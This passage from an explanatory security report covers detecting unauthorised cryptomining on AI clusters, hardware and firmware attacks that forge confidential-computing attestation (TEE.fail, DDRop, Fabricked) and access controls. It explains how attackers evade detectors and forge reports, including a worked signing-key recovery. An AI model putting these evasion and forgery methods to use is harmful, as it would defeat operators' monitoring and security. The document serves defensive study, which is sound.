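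This method needs no software on the nodes. A single ordinary computer processed up to 4,000 connections per second. A miner can evade it by sending the traffic through a VPN or a chain of proxies, padding packets to change their size, or using a private pool that answers only known customers. The peer-to-peer miner that Akamai described would probably defeat the follow-up check, because the outside address belongs to another peer, which may not respond like a pool. A long-lasting connection from a training node to an unknown address is still worth investigating.

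### System calls

A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data. Miners make some calls unusually often. XMRig, for instance, frequently makes one that gives up the processor so that another program can run.

CryptoGuard looks for these patterns in two stages, so that it doesn't have to analyse every process on every machine:

1. A small program on each host counts its system calls by type. A neural network on a central server uses the counts to decide whether the host looks suspicious.
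2. If it does, a second network examines the sequence of calls that each process made over the last 30 to 90 seconds. It classifies each process as harmless or as one of two groups of miners.

The counts take up little memory because they are approximate. In one version, the program keeps three rows of 272 counters. Each row uses a different hash function to assign every type of call to one of its counters. Two types may share a counter, which can make a count too high but never too low, so the program uses the lowest of the three counts for each type.

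Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard on 50 virtual machines with 123 samples of mining malware from 2021. The legitimate programs were three web servers and two databases, under heavy artificial load. The researchers report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of miners found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Across two types of neural network, the average score was 96.12% for finding suspicious hosts and 92.26% for identifying the miner. The better network scored 96.67% at identifying the miner. Scores were about 98% whether the miner was limited to an eighth or three quarters of the processor. The whole process took about 85 seconds.

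CryptoGuard's overhead is less clear. The paper's headline figure is 0.06%, because monitoring raised the host's processor use from 0.29% to 0.35%. But when web servers and databases were under load, CryptoGuard raised those programs' processor use by an average of 10.97%. The larger figure is probably a better guide to the overhead on a busy machine, because a program that makes more system calls gives the monitor more work.

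None of the programs in CryptoGuard's tests used a GPU or trained a model. Training programs have many threads that wait for one another, so they may make some of the same system calls as a miner. A GPU miner does most of its work on the GPU, where it makes no system calls. CryptoGuard might therefore raise many more false alarms and miss many more miners on an AI cluster.

Miners can evade CryptoGuard by spreading their calls over several processes or mixing in harmless activity. For an intruder with root, it is easier to stop the monitoring program or alter the data it gets from the kernel. Park and colleagues assume that the miner does not try to gain extra privileges, but SANSAR's attacker had root and installed a kernel rootkit.

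### How much published accuracy figures are worth

In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (October 2026) tested six common machine-learning methods. They found no public dataset of cloud cryptojacking, so they used two substitutes. DS2OS contains traffic between internet-connected devices, and NSL-KDD is an older collection of network intrusions. Neither includes the data a cloud operator would have, such as containers' resource use or unusual bills.

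One method was 99.996% accurate when it used every column in the DS2OS dataset, mainly because the people who recorded the data ran the attacks in separate blocks of time, so the timestamp almost revealed which records were attacks. Removing the timestamp reduced the F1 score for attacks from 0.999 to 0.90. With only five columns that described behaviour, the score was 0.59.

On the NSL-KDD dataset, the methods were more than 99.5% accurate when the researchers split the training data at random, so that the same kinds of attack appeared in both halves. On the official test set, which includes kinds of attack missing from the training data, accuracy was 77% to 80%, and the methods missed about a third or more of the attacks.

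These results are a good reason to check how each published test divided its data, although the substitutes are too different from a GPU cluster to show the true accuracy of any mining detector. CryptoGuard's first stage was trained on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested on the last 90 seconds of the same recordings. Its score shows that it can recognise familiar miners running beside familiar servers, which is much easier than finding a new miner. CryptoCatch found about 99% of mining traffic when its test data came from the same collection as its training data, but only 88% in the later campus test. I would treat most published figures as upper limits.

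### A hundred false alarms a day

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use when infections are rare. Suppose an owner checks 10,000 nodes once a day and five of them are infected. If the detector finds a share $r$ of infected nodes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{5r}{5r + 9{,}995f}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% gives the owner about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the detector finds all five infections, fewer than one alarm in 20 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the false ones take up about 25 hours of staff time a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% before half the alarms were real.

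Chakravorty and Elsayed saw the same effect in DS2OS, even though attacks made up almost 3% of their test data. Most of their methods had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, and about 57% of the alarms were false. One method raised almost no false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, only about one false alarm a day would pass both. In practice, an unusual but legitimate program might well trigger both checks. Requiring two alarms also means missing more miners. If two detectors each find 90% of miners and their misses are unrelated, both will flag only 81%. CryptoCatch's second check works well because it tests something different: the software first looks for traffic that resembles mining, then checks whether the address belongs to a pool.

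### GPU readings and instructions

GPU readings can show what kind of work a card is doing as well as how busy it is. Tajdari and her co-author, Robi Rahman, trained a classifier on nine NVML readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

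The non-training workloads included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, but the study tested only whether a GPU was training a model. An owner could use the same test to find nodes that are supposed to be training but don't appear to be. Investigating those nodes might reveal a miner, though the researchers didn't test this. They did try disguising training as mining, but a thief would want to disguise mining as training.

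Collecting these readings takes almost no resources, but an intruder with root access can forge them, as SANSAR's intruder did. Tajdari and Rahman say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware if whoever controls the machine's software can't be trusted.

More detailed measurements can show which instructions a GPU executes and how it uses its memory. Ravencoin mining reads memory constantly, so it should look quite different from training, which alternates between long calculations and updates to the weights. Pearl mining would probably be harder to recognise because its arithmetic resembles that of AI workloads.

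Continuous measurement at this level can slow jobs far too much. Tajdari and Rahman cite a monitoring method with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, which would make a one-hour job take 13 to 54 hours. An owner could run it briefly on a suspicious node, but a miner could pause when the measurement starts. Tajdari and Rahman also describe a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, who used a processor's built-in performance counters to find hidden miners. Those researchers expected that a miner could avoid detection by working less, though it would earn less.

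### Bills and job records

A bill can reveal computing that never appears in the owner's monitoring, such as new machines that a thief started with a stolen key. Job records can show that a node was busy when nobody had reserved it. Most owners already have both, so the main work is comparing them.

Suppose a scheduler assigned 6,000 GPU-hours of jobs on Tuesday, but the cloud provider charged for 6,400. The owner has reason to investigate the extra 400 hours, which might be theft or idle machines that somebody forgot to shut down.

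Bills can arrive too late to prevent serious losses, because stolen access to language models has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. They are also less useful for hardware the company owns, where mining on idle GPUs adds only to the electricity bill. A thief can avoid a mismatch in the job records by submitting the miner as a normal job from a stolen account. The ShadowRay attackers' jobs were visible in the victims' own dashboards, but someone had to check the dashboards and recognise that the jobs were unauthorised.

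### Power measured outside the server

A meter in the rack's power supply works independently of the server's software, so it can reveal false GPU readings. For example, an altered copy of NVML might report that each of a server's eight GPUs is drawing 100 to 200 watts, or 0.8 to 1.6 kilowatts in total. If each GPU is really drawing 400 watts, the meter will register 3.2 kilowatts for the GPUs alone, at least 1.6 kilowatts more than the software reports.

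The meter's reading also includes the processors, memory, fans and any other servers on the same supply. An owner who knows their usual consumption to within a few hundred watts would still notice the gap. A thief could shrink the gap by mining more slowly, or mine only when the owner expects the GPUs to be busy. If the miner replaces a training job, total power may look normal.

Detailed electrical measurements can help identify what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had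 not seen before.

Training was easiest to recognise when the GPU updated the model's weights, because the GPU's current briefly dropped. The researchers tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect mixed a few small updates into a long stream of inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this method detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in current raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

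None of the 25 non-AI workloads was mining, so the study doesn't show that the probe could identify a miner. It plausibly could, because mining has no weight updates. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite MagTracer, a 2023 system that detects mining from the magnetic fields that GPUs give off.

The probe would not replace the rack meter, because it measures only rapid changes in current and so can't give the GPU's total power consumption. It also has to be installed on the server's power cables, so fitting probes to thousands of nodes would take much more work than reading the meters already in a rack. The study used only one GPU.

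A system that detects unauthorised computing by looking for unusual behaviour needs a baseline recorded while only permitted work is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a GPU's current with earlier recordings of permitted work, and considers what happens if someone runs other work while those recordings are being made. Similarly, if a cryptocurrency miner is already running when a cluster owner records the baseline, the extra load will look normal from then on.

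### Measuring a whole data centre

A meter on the building's power supply would be cheaper than a probe on every server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether an outside inspector could use such a meter to find a large training run that the operator was hiding. Many GPUs training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle.

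The power cycle of a training run drifts in length when parts of the cluster slow down, so a search for a fixed frequency can fail. One method splits five minutes of power readings into short overlapping segments and finds the strongest frequencies in each. It then traces a strong signal from segment to segment, penalising jumps between frequencies. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so many power records are probably too coarse.

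An operator can disguise the cycle by varying how much data the GPUs process before each update. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Weak evidence from many windows added up over a whole day, so the detection method still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to learn as much.

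All the detection results come from simulated power data. The simulation of training was based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulation of inference themselves and had not checked it against real readings. Some legitimate programs also draw power in a regular cycle, and large batteries could smooth out the signal before it reached the meter.

The method would probably not find an intruder's miner, because mining doesn't have the training cycle and one server's 3.2 kilowatts would be tiny compared with the consumption of 10,000 nodes. The underlying idea may be more useful if applied to the length of training steps. In this kind of training, every GPU waits for the slowest one, so a miner that slows one node should slow the whole run. The owner could look for this delay in records from other nodes. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this, and overheating or a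 congested network can also slow training.

### What root on one node can't falsify

| Signal | Where the record comes from | What an intruder with root on the node can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVML readings | The node | Replace them with false values |
| System calls | The node's kernel | Stop the monitor or alter its data |
| Network traffic | A switch or gateway | Disguise the traffic or send less of it |
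| Job records | The scheduler's server | Mine while an approved job is running |
| Cloud bill | The provider | Avoid extra charges by using only machines already running |
| Power | A meter in the rack | Mine more slowly |

The best way to detect unauthorised computing is to combine readings from a rack power meter, network records from a gateway and job records from a separate scheduler. An intruder with root on one node can't rewrite any of these unless root also gives access to the systems that store them. Power readings from the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) are a riskier substitute for the rack meter, because an intruder with root may be able to reach the BMC from the server.

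A miner running at full speed on a node that the scheduler lists as idle will show up as unexplained power use. If the intruder waits until an approved job is running, the miner still has to communicate with a pool or relay, and it may slow the job down. The hardest miner to detect is one that runs slowly beside a real training job and hides its traffic in a VPN. It could go unnoticed for a long time, but it would earn little. At a quarter of full speed, eight A100s mining Ravencoin would have earned about 74 cents a day in early November 2026.

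## What changes when an attacker can touch the hardware?

Someone who can reach the hardware, such as a technician, can unplug a power meter in the rack, whose readings an intruder with root on a node can't rewrite. They can also walk out with a drive, or fit a device that records what passes between the processor and its memory. Chip makers offer encrypted memory and signed reports as protection, even against the machine's own operator. Since September 2025, researchers have forged those reports with less than $1,000 of equipment, and sometimes with software alone.

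### Who can get to a server

Drives are the easiest hardware to steal, and a single drive can hold a large model's weights. Drives also leave the building legitimately when they fail or the owner replaces them, so repair contractors and recyclers can end up with them too. Encryption prevents any of these people from reading the data if the owner keeps the key somewhere else. But some servers unlock their own drives at startup, so a thief who takes the whole server may also get the means to unlock the data.

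A repair contractor has a legitimate reason to open a server and switch it on. He could boot it from a USB stick with his own operating system, swap a component, or plug a laptop into the maintenance port that leads to the BMC. Attackers on the network needed a software flaw to take over BMCs, but a contractor may have the password.

People who ship or install servers can tamper with a machine before its owner first uses it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way to reach a server's memory, along with access by corrupt technicians, administrators and contractors, and by police who compel a provider to let them in. Tampering before delivery is hard to spot because the owner has no record of the untouched machine to compare it with.

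A hosting provider can do all of these things at any time. It also has root access to the host and chooses its boot firmware.

### Secure boot and encrypted memory

Secure boot checks the software that a server loads as it starts. The motherboard's firmware uses a stored public key to check the bootloader's signature before running it. The bootloader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel can check its drivers. If somebody has altered one of these files, its signature no longer matches and the startup stops. On a node that accepts only signed drivers, SANSAR's rootkit should have failed to load, unless the attacker had also made the node accept their own key. Secure boot gives little protection against someone who can replace the firmware that makes the first check, or against a provider who decides which keys to accept.

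It also doesn't hide any data, since root can normally read every program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so the host's operating system can read only encrypted data. Intel's SGX protects single programs this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM.

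A confidential VM also helps against an intruder who breaks in over the internet. Even with root access to the host, he can't simply read the weights or training data inside the VM. But he can shut the VM down or mine on any GPUs outside it, because the encryption protects data, not computing time.

### One attestation exchange, step by step

The customer can't see whether a rented server really has these protections switched on. Attestation answers that question with a signed statement from the hardware. Suppose a company wants to run its own model on a rented server with eight GPUs, without letting the provider copy the weights. It uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a key server in its own office. The exchange then runs as follows:

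1. The key server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The hardware supplies its measurements, which are hashes of software and settings. The processor measured the VM's initial contents when the VM started. Each GPU measures its own firmware and settings, including whether its confidential mode is on.
3. The processor and the GPUs sign these measurements together with the challenge, each with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The VM also puts a public key of its own into the processor's report.
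4. The key server checks the signatures against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent. It compares the hashes with expected values, which the company calculated in advance from the software it meant to run.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only the VM can decrypt it. The VM then unlocks the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

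*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this two-part check, with one report from an Intel processor and another from the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. It does not encrypt the GPU's own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the GPU controls which programs may read that memory but stores the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. This is less of a weakness on the largest GPUs, because their memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, with no slot where an attacker could insert a device.

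A valid report proves only that the right software started. If the company's inference server has a known flaw, the hashes will still match, and an intruder can get in through the flaw.

### Reading a signing key through encrypted memory

Anyone who has a processor's signing key can forge any report from it. In October 2025, researchers extracted such a key from an Intel server in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise the attack in *Poster*.

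The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. The equipment cost under $1,000, which they contrast with the figure of about $170,000 in earlier work, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). Their setup could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they modified the operating system's kernel to keep the data they wanted on that channel. An attacker therefore needs root access to the host as well as physical access to the rack.

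The interposer sees only encrypted data, but server processors encrypt memory in a way that leaks information, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted form). An attacker can't decrypt a ciphertext directly, but he can recognise one he has seen before. If he learns what data it stands for, he can record the match and read that ciphertext whenever it reappears.

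This is enough to expose a key because of how signing works. For each signature, the processor picks a secret number $k$ that it never uses again. If $z$ is the hash of the message, $d$ the private key and $n$ a fixed public number, the signature consists of a number $r$, which depends on $k$, and

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n.$$

The notation "mod $n$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$. Everyone can see $r$, $s$ and $z$. Someone who also learns $k$ can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

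$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n.$$

For example, if $n = 23$, $z = 5$, $r = 3$ and $s = 18$, an attacker who learns that $k = 4$ calculates $18 \times 4 - 5 = 67$, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. Dividing 21 by 3 gives the private key, 7. Real keys have around 77 digits, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time.

The signing software reveals $k$ through its memory use. To save time, it fills a table with precomputed values, then uses each successive group of a few bits of $k$ to choose an entry. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit $k$ needs 64 choices. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted entries, matched each choice to it, and recovered $k$ after watching the software produce a single signature.

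The extracted key came from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and it could be used to sign reports for any other computer. A thief can therefore buy one suitable server, take its key at home and pose as a secure machine, without entering the data centre that holds the victim's model.

A month earlier, the WireTap attack had exposed an SGX signing key in a similar way on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The equipment for WireTap also cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail showed that moving to DDR5, the current generation, had not solved the problem.

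Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The leak is serious for the customer, but the key is not AMD's own attestation key. An interposer can expose Intel's attestation keys because they pass through main memory, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*.

### What the attack did to NVIDIA's protection

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without TEE protection. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, and did not extract a key from a GPU or break its encryption.

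This works because the customer relies on software in the confidential VM to fetch the report from the attached GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can replace that software with a version that passes on a report from a GPU elsewhere. In the example above, the key server would accept both reports as valid and send the model's key to an unprotected machine.

The demonstration used dstack, a tool for running containers in confidential VMs, and covered two applications, including a web interface for a language model. Other software might link the two reports more tightly, but outsiders have trouble checking how well NVIDIA's own components link them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from incomplete documents because only the kernel module had public source code.

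### Replaying old memory

An attacker can also tamper with encrypted memory without being able to read it. Server TEEs encrypt their data but don't check that it is current, so an old ciphertext still decrypts normally if the attacker puts it back.

The 2025 Battering RAM attack used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory, that costs less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, which led the research. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the processor's check for faulty memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects some requests to a different place in memory. This lets the attacker save a victim's ciphertext and later put it back at the same address when his own program is using that address. If the processor encrypts both programs with the same key, it decrypts the victim's data for the attacker, including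 any signing key. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.

DDR5's different command system makes that redirection impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues avoided this problem by making the memory ignore selected writes. Their interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it and keeps the old contents. It then blocks the error signal that would have alerted the processor.

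On Intel's TDX, this lets an attacker forge a report without stealing any key:

1. The attacker starts a confidential VM of his own, containing whatever backdoor he wants.
2. The host gives the VM a new page of memory for its page tables. Intel's trusted firmware tries to clear the page first, but the interposer drops those writes. The attacker's prepared entries survive.
3. These entries let his VM reach any address in the server's memory, including the record of what the VM contained when it started.
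4. He overwrites that record with the hash of legitimate software and requests a report. Intel's firmware signs the false hash.

The same access can expose someone else's VM. The attacker scrambles the settings of the victim's VM, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on a debugging mode that lets the host read everything inside. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. The attacker then restores the original settings, so the victim's attestation still looks normal.

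Intel offers a stronger integrity mode that prevents this second attack but not the forged report, because the attacker forges the report by altering data under his own VM's key. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Server memory | Technologies attacked | Cost of equipment | Main result |
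| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Exposed a key that signs SGX reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirected and replayed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Exposed an Intel key that signs SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Made Intel's firmware sign a false TDX report |

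The $159 is the cost of parts per device when building ten, and excludes labour and design. The researchers have published their design, so nobody has to repeat that work. Their device also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the server down and needed bulky equipment beside it. After one short visit to install the device, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

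### Forgery without touching the machine

A dishonest provider may not need an interposer. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the provider's startup firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route traffic within the processor. Malicious firmware can skip this step and then discard the writes that AMD's security processor makes to set up its table of who may access which memory. The security processor still reports success, and the provider can read the customer's VM or forge its attestation. The attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors.

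*Mior* (2026), published in September, describes a related attack that routes the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) had shown how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors, again using only software.

AMD promises protection against malicious firmware, so it treated Fabricked as a flaw, gave it a CVE number and released firmware updates. That promise doesn't cover interposers, so AMD has planned no fix for TEE.fail.

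### Is "out of scope" a fair answer?

AMD plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also places physical attacks out of scope. Intel had already declined to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM, pointing to a 2021 document that disclosed the limits of its memory encryption. Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

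The companies didn't invent this exclusion to excuse a failure, and it is reasonable for some customers. A firm that keeps its GPUs in its own locked building mainly needs protection from remote intruders, who can't fit an interposer. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't trust the provider, which owns the rack and so has physical access to the hardware. For them, the exclusion removes much of what they are paying for. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they rely on, which in effect asks these customers to trust the provider.

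How much physical access matters depends on the provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. A stranger with an interposer is unlikely to get past these. The same post notes that a standard Intel attestation from Google's cloud contained nothing signed by Google to show where the machine was. Google publishes its firmware, so someone could run it outside Google's data centres and produce a report that looked the same. Smaller hosting companies had the same gap. Microsoft's Azure did provide a signature, but its hardware report covered Microsoft's software layer and not the customer's operating system.

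Attestation is therefore least useful to customers who rent a cheap GPU server from an unknown host. The host controls the hardware and the startup firmware, and can use one extracted key to pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one. Several blockchain networks had let strangers join if their machines passed attestation. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

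### Proving who holds the machine

Sakurai proposes a second certificate, signed by the organisation that runs the data centre. It contains the processor's unique serial number, and the customer checks that the attestation report comes from the same processor. A report signed with a key stolen from a server outside the data centre then fails the check, because Intel's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation hasn't certified. The check takes a few milliseconds. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells or scraps a machine.

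Intel has its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for Intel processors only. The forum post describes its tools as unfinished, but Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that Intel now ships the scheme with its attestation software. AMD has a comparable scheme intended for cloud providers.

Such a certificate shows who is responsible for a machine, but not whether its guards are alert or its staff are honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The customer also has to be sure that it is connected to the machine it checked. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that an attacker could divert a customer's encrypted connection to a compromised machine even though the attestation came from a genuine one. Researchers had tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the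 connection, and none prevented this.

A customer could instead spread work over several providers, but this helps only with forged results. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. If five of them run the same calculation, one honest provider is enough to expose a wrong answer from the others. But if all five hold a copy of the model, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest rises to $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, so secret weights are safer with one carefully chosen provider.

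### Locks, cameras and seals

No update will stop interposers on current servers, so the operator has to keep attackers away from the memory slots. Schneier (2025) estimates in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes, and the estimate in the forum post is about 15, so an ordinary repair visit would be long enough.

| Measure | Attack it limits | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
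| Locked cages and doors | Theft, or tampering by other companies' staff in a shared building | The attacker has a key |
| Two-person access | One technician fitting a device or removing a drive | The two collude, or the second doesn't watch |
| Cameras | Unrecorded visits to a rack | Nobody reviews the recording, or a body blocks the view of the open server |
| Tamper-evident seals | Secret opening of a server in transit or in the rack | The attacker has spare seals, or repairs break them so often that staff stop caring |
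| Checks on delivered hardware | Interposers or altered parts fitted before delivery | The inspector doesn't know what the genuine board looks like |
| Encryption and destruction of old drives | Reading data from a discarded or stolen drive | A drive goes missing before it reaches the shredder |
| Separate maintenance network | Reaching every BMC by plugging a laptop in at one machine | The port in the rack leads directly to that network |

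Two-person access is worth the extra wages mainly if technicians can't choose their partners. If two of 200 technicians are corrupt, the chance of sending a corrupt one is 1 in 100 when technicians work alone, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both corrupt is 1 in 19,900. If the two corrupt technicians can arrange to share a shift, the rule no longer protects against them.

TEE.fail and DDRop need root on the host as well as a device on the memory, so the operator can also make these attacks harder by keeping the two kinds of access separate. Staff who work on the racks shouldn't have root, and administrators shouldn't go to the racks alone. A technician could still restart a server with his own operating system, so the operator should lock the startup settings and investigate any unscheduled restart. The provider's management can overrule all of these rules.

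Checks on deliveries should include opening some servers and comparing the memory slots with photographs of a known good machine. An interposer like DDRop's is a visible extra board, so a trained inspector has a fair chance of noticing it. An internally altered memory module would be much harder to recognise. Checking firmware hashes won't reveal either, because neither changes the firmware.

The public evidence for the attacks is much better than the evidence for these physical defences. The researchers demonstrated that interposers work, but did not test whether a guard, a seal or a delivery inspection would have stopped them. The account of Google's data centre lists its measures, including the destruction of old drives, but not how often they have caught an insider. Destroying drives needs the least testing, because nobody can read a thoroughly shredded drive, and the operator can count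 drives to make sure that each one reaches the shredder. To test two-person access, seals and delivery checks, the operator could hire testers to fit harmless dummy interposers and count how many its staff find.

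## Which access controls limit the damage?

Most known attacks on AI clusters came over a network, so an owner's access rules matter more often than physical security. An intruder has to reach a service, get it to accept a job, start a program, find something worth taking and connect to a machine outside the cluster. Different controls interrupt each step, but every control has a known workaround, so an owner needs several.

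### Reaching the job interface

A server can have several network addresses, some private and some public. Software that listens on all of them accepts connections from anyone on the internet unless a firewall blocks them. Lumelsky and Elbaz therefore advise owners to run Ray on one private address. Researchers then connect through a virtual private network or a gateway server. The NIST draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving administrators a separate route to the management servers, so that an attacker who gets into the users' network can't reach those servers from there.

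A private network doesn't protect against someone already inside it, such as an intruder whose malicious package runs on a researcher's laptop. The job interface therefore has to check identity too. Ray's token doesn't distinguish between users, but the owner can put a proxy in front of Ray that checks each user's login and permissions and forwards only the requests that user is allowed to make. The firewall has to block every other route to the interface, or the intruder can bypass the proxy.

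Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware security key, besides a password or key file. It would have made the key files stolen in 2020 much less useful. The NIST draft recommends it when a user logs in to the cluster and again when they switch to another account. Nodes may still connect to each other without it, since a job running on eight nodes can't pause until someone presents a security key. An intruder who takes over a session after the user has logged in avoids the check.

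### Limiting what one account can do

The scheduler can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account. Under the NIST draft, users can log in only to nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. They can read and write files through the file system but can't log in to the storage servers. Teams that run untrusted code or hold valuable models need separate clusters, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs from one another, and containers share the host's kernel.

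Administrators need limits too. Guo and colleagues advise them not to run ordinary jobs from accounts with root access. HPCwire (2023) reports that MIT removed direct root access from its management zone. Its administrators instead use sudo, which runs individual commands as root and logs them.

Stolen credentials do less harm if they expire quickly and permit little. An identity service could give each job a token that lasts an hour and only lets the job read one dataset and save new checkpoints to one folder. A token stolen at a random moment would work for another 30 minutes on average. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the theft, by which time an hour-long token would have expired.

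Short-lived tokens give little protection against an intruder who stays on the node, because he can keep requesting new ones. Narrow permissions are the better defence. Lumelsky and Elbaz found compromised Ray machines with access to roles in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. A role gives temporary credentials to programs on the machine, so an intruder may not need to steal a password.

The orchestration framework can also refuse to start a container unless someone the owner trusts has signed its image. This keeps out images that contain hidden miners or are built to attack the host, like the one that exploited NVIDIA's container software. But an approved image that includes Python can still download a miner after it starts. The NIST draft says that a list of permitted programs may be impractical where researchers constantly write new ones, and recommends isolating their programs from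 one another.

### Egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses a node may contact. Allowing outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses can stop malware downloads, reverse shells, mining and the upload of stolen data. Blocking unusual ports is not enough, because Lumelsky and Elbaz found miners using port 443, the normal port for encrypted web traffic.

Malware can also come from permitted addresses. ShadowRay's attackers kept theirs on GitLab and GitHub, which many researchers use every day. An owner can run an internal mirror, a server with copies of approved packages, so that the nodes never contact those sites directly.

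A list of permitted services stops ordinary mining, because the miner can't reach its pool, but it may not stop theft. If the list includes Amazon's storage service, an intruder can upload the company's data to his own Amazon account. The owner can close that route by allowing connections only to the company's own storage accounts. The intruder can still delete or alter any data the stolen account has write access to.

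Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic further protects large models. At one megabit per second, copying the 140-gigabyte model described earlier would take 13 days instead of 19 minutes. The same connection could still carry about 30,000 word fragments of ordinary answers per second, at four bytes each.

### Spending limits and logs

A quota caps what an account can use, while a spending alert only warns that the bill is rising. Suppose a thief runs up charges at $100,000 a day, the billing data is eight hours old and staff take another four hours to respond. The owner loses $50,000 before anyone cancels the key. A quota of $5,000 a day would have capped the loss at that amount. The quota has to cover calls to language models as well as new machines, in every region where the account can buy them. It won't stop mining on machines the company already rents, so the scheduler needs its own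 limit on GPU-hours.

Logs don't stop an attack, but the owner can use them to see what an intruder did if the nodes copy them straight to a separate system that the intruder can't alter. The record of who submitted a job should come from the proxy or scheduler, not from a node that the intruder may control.

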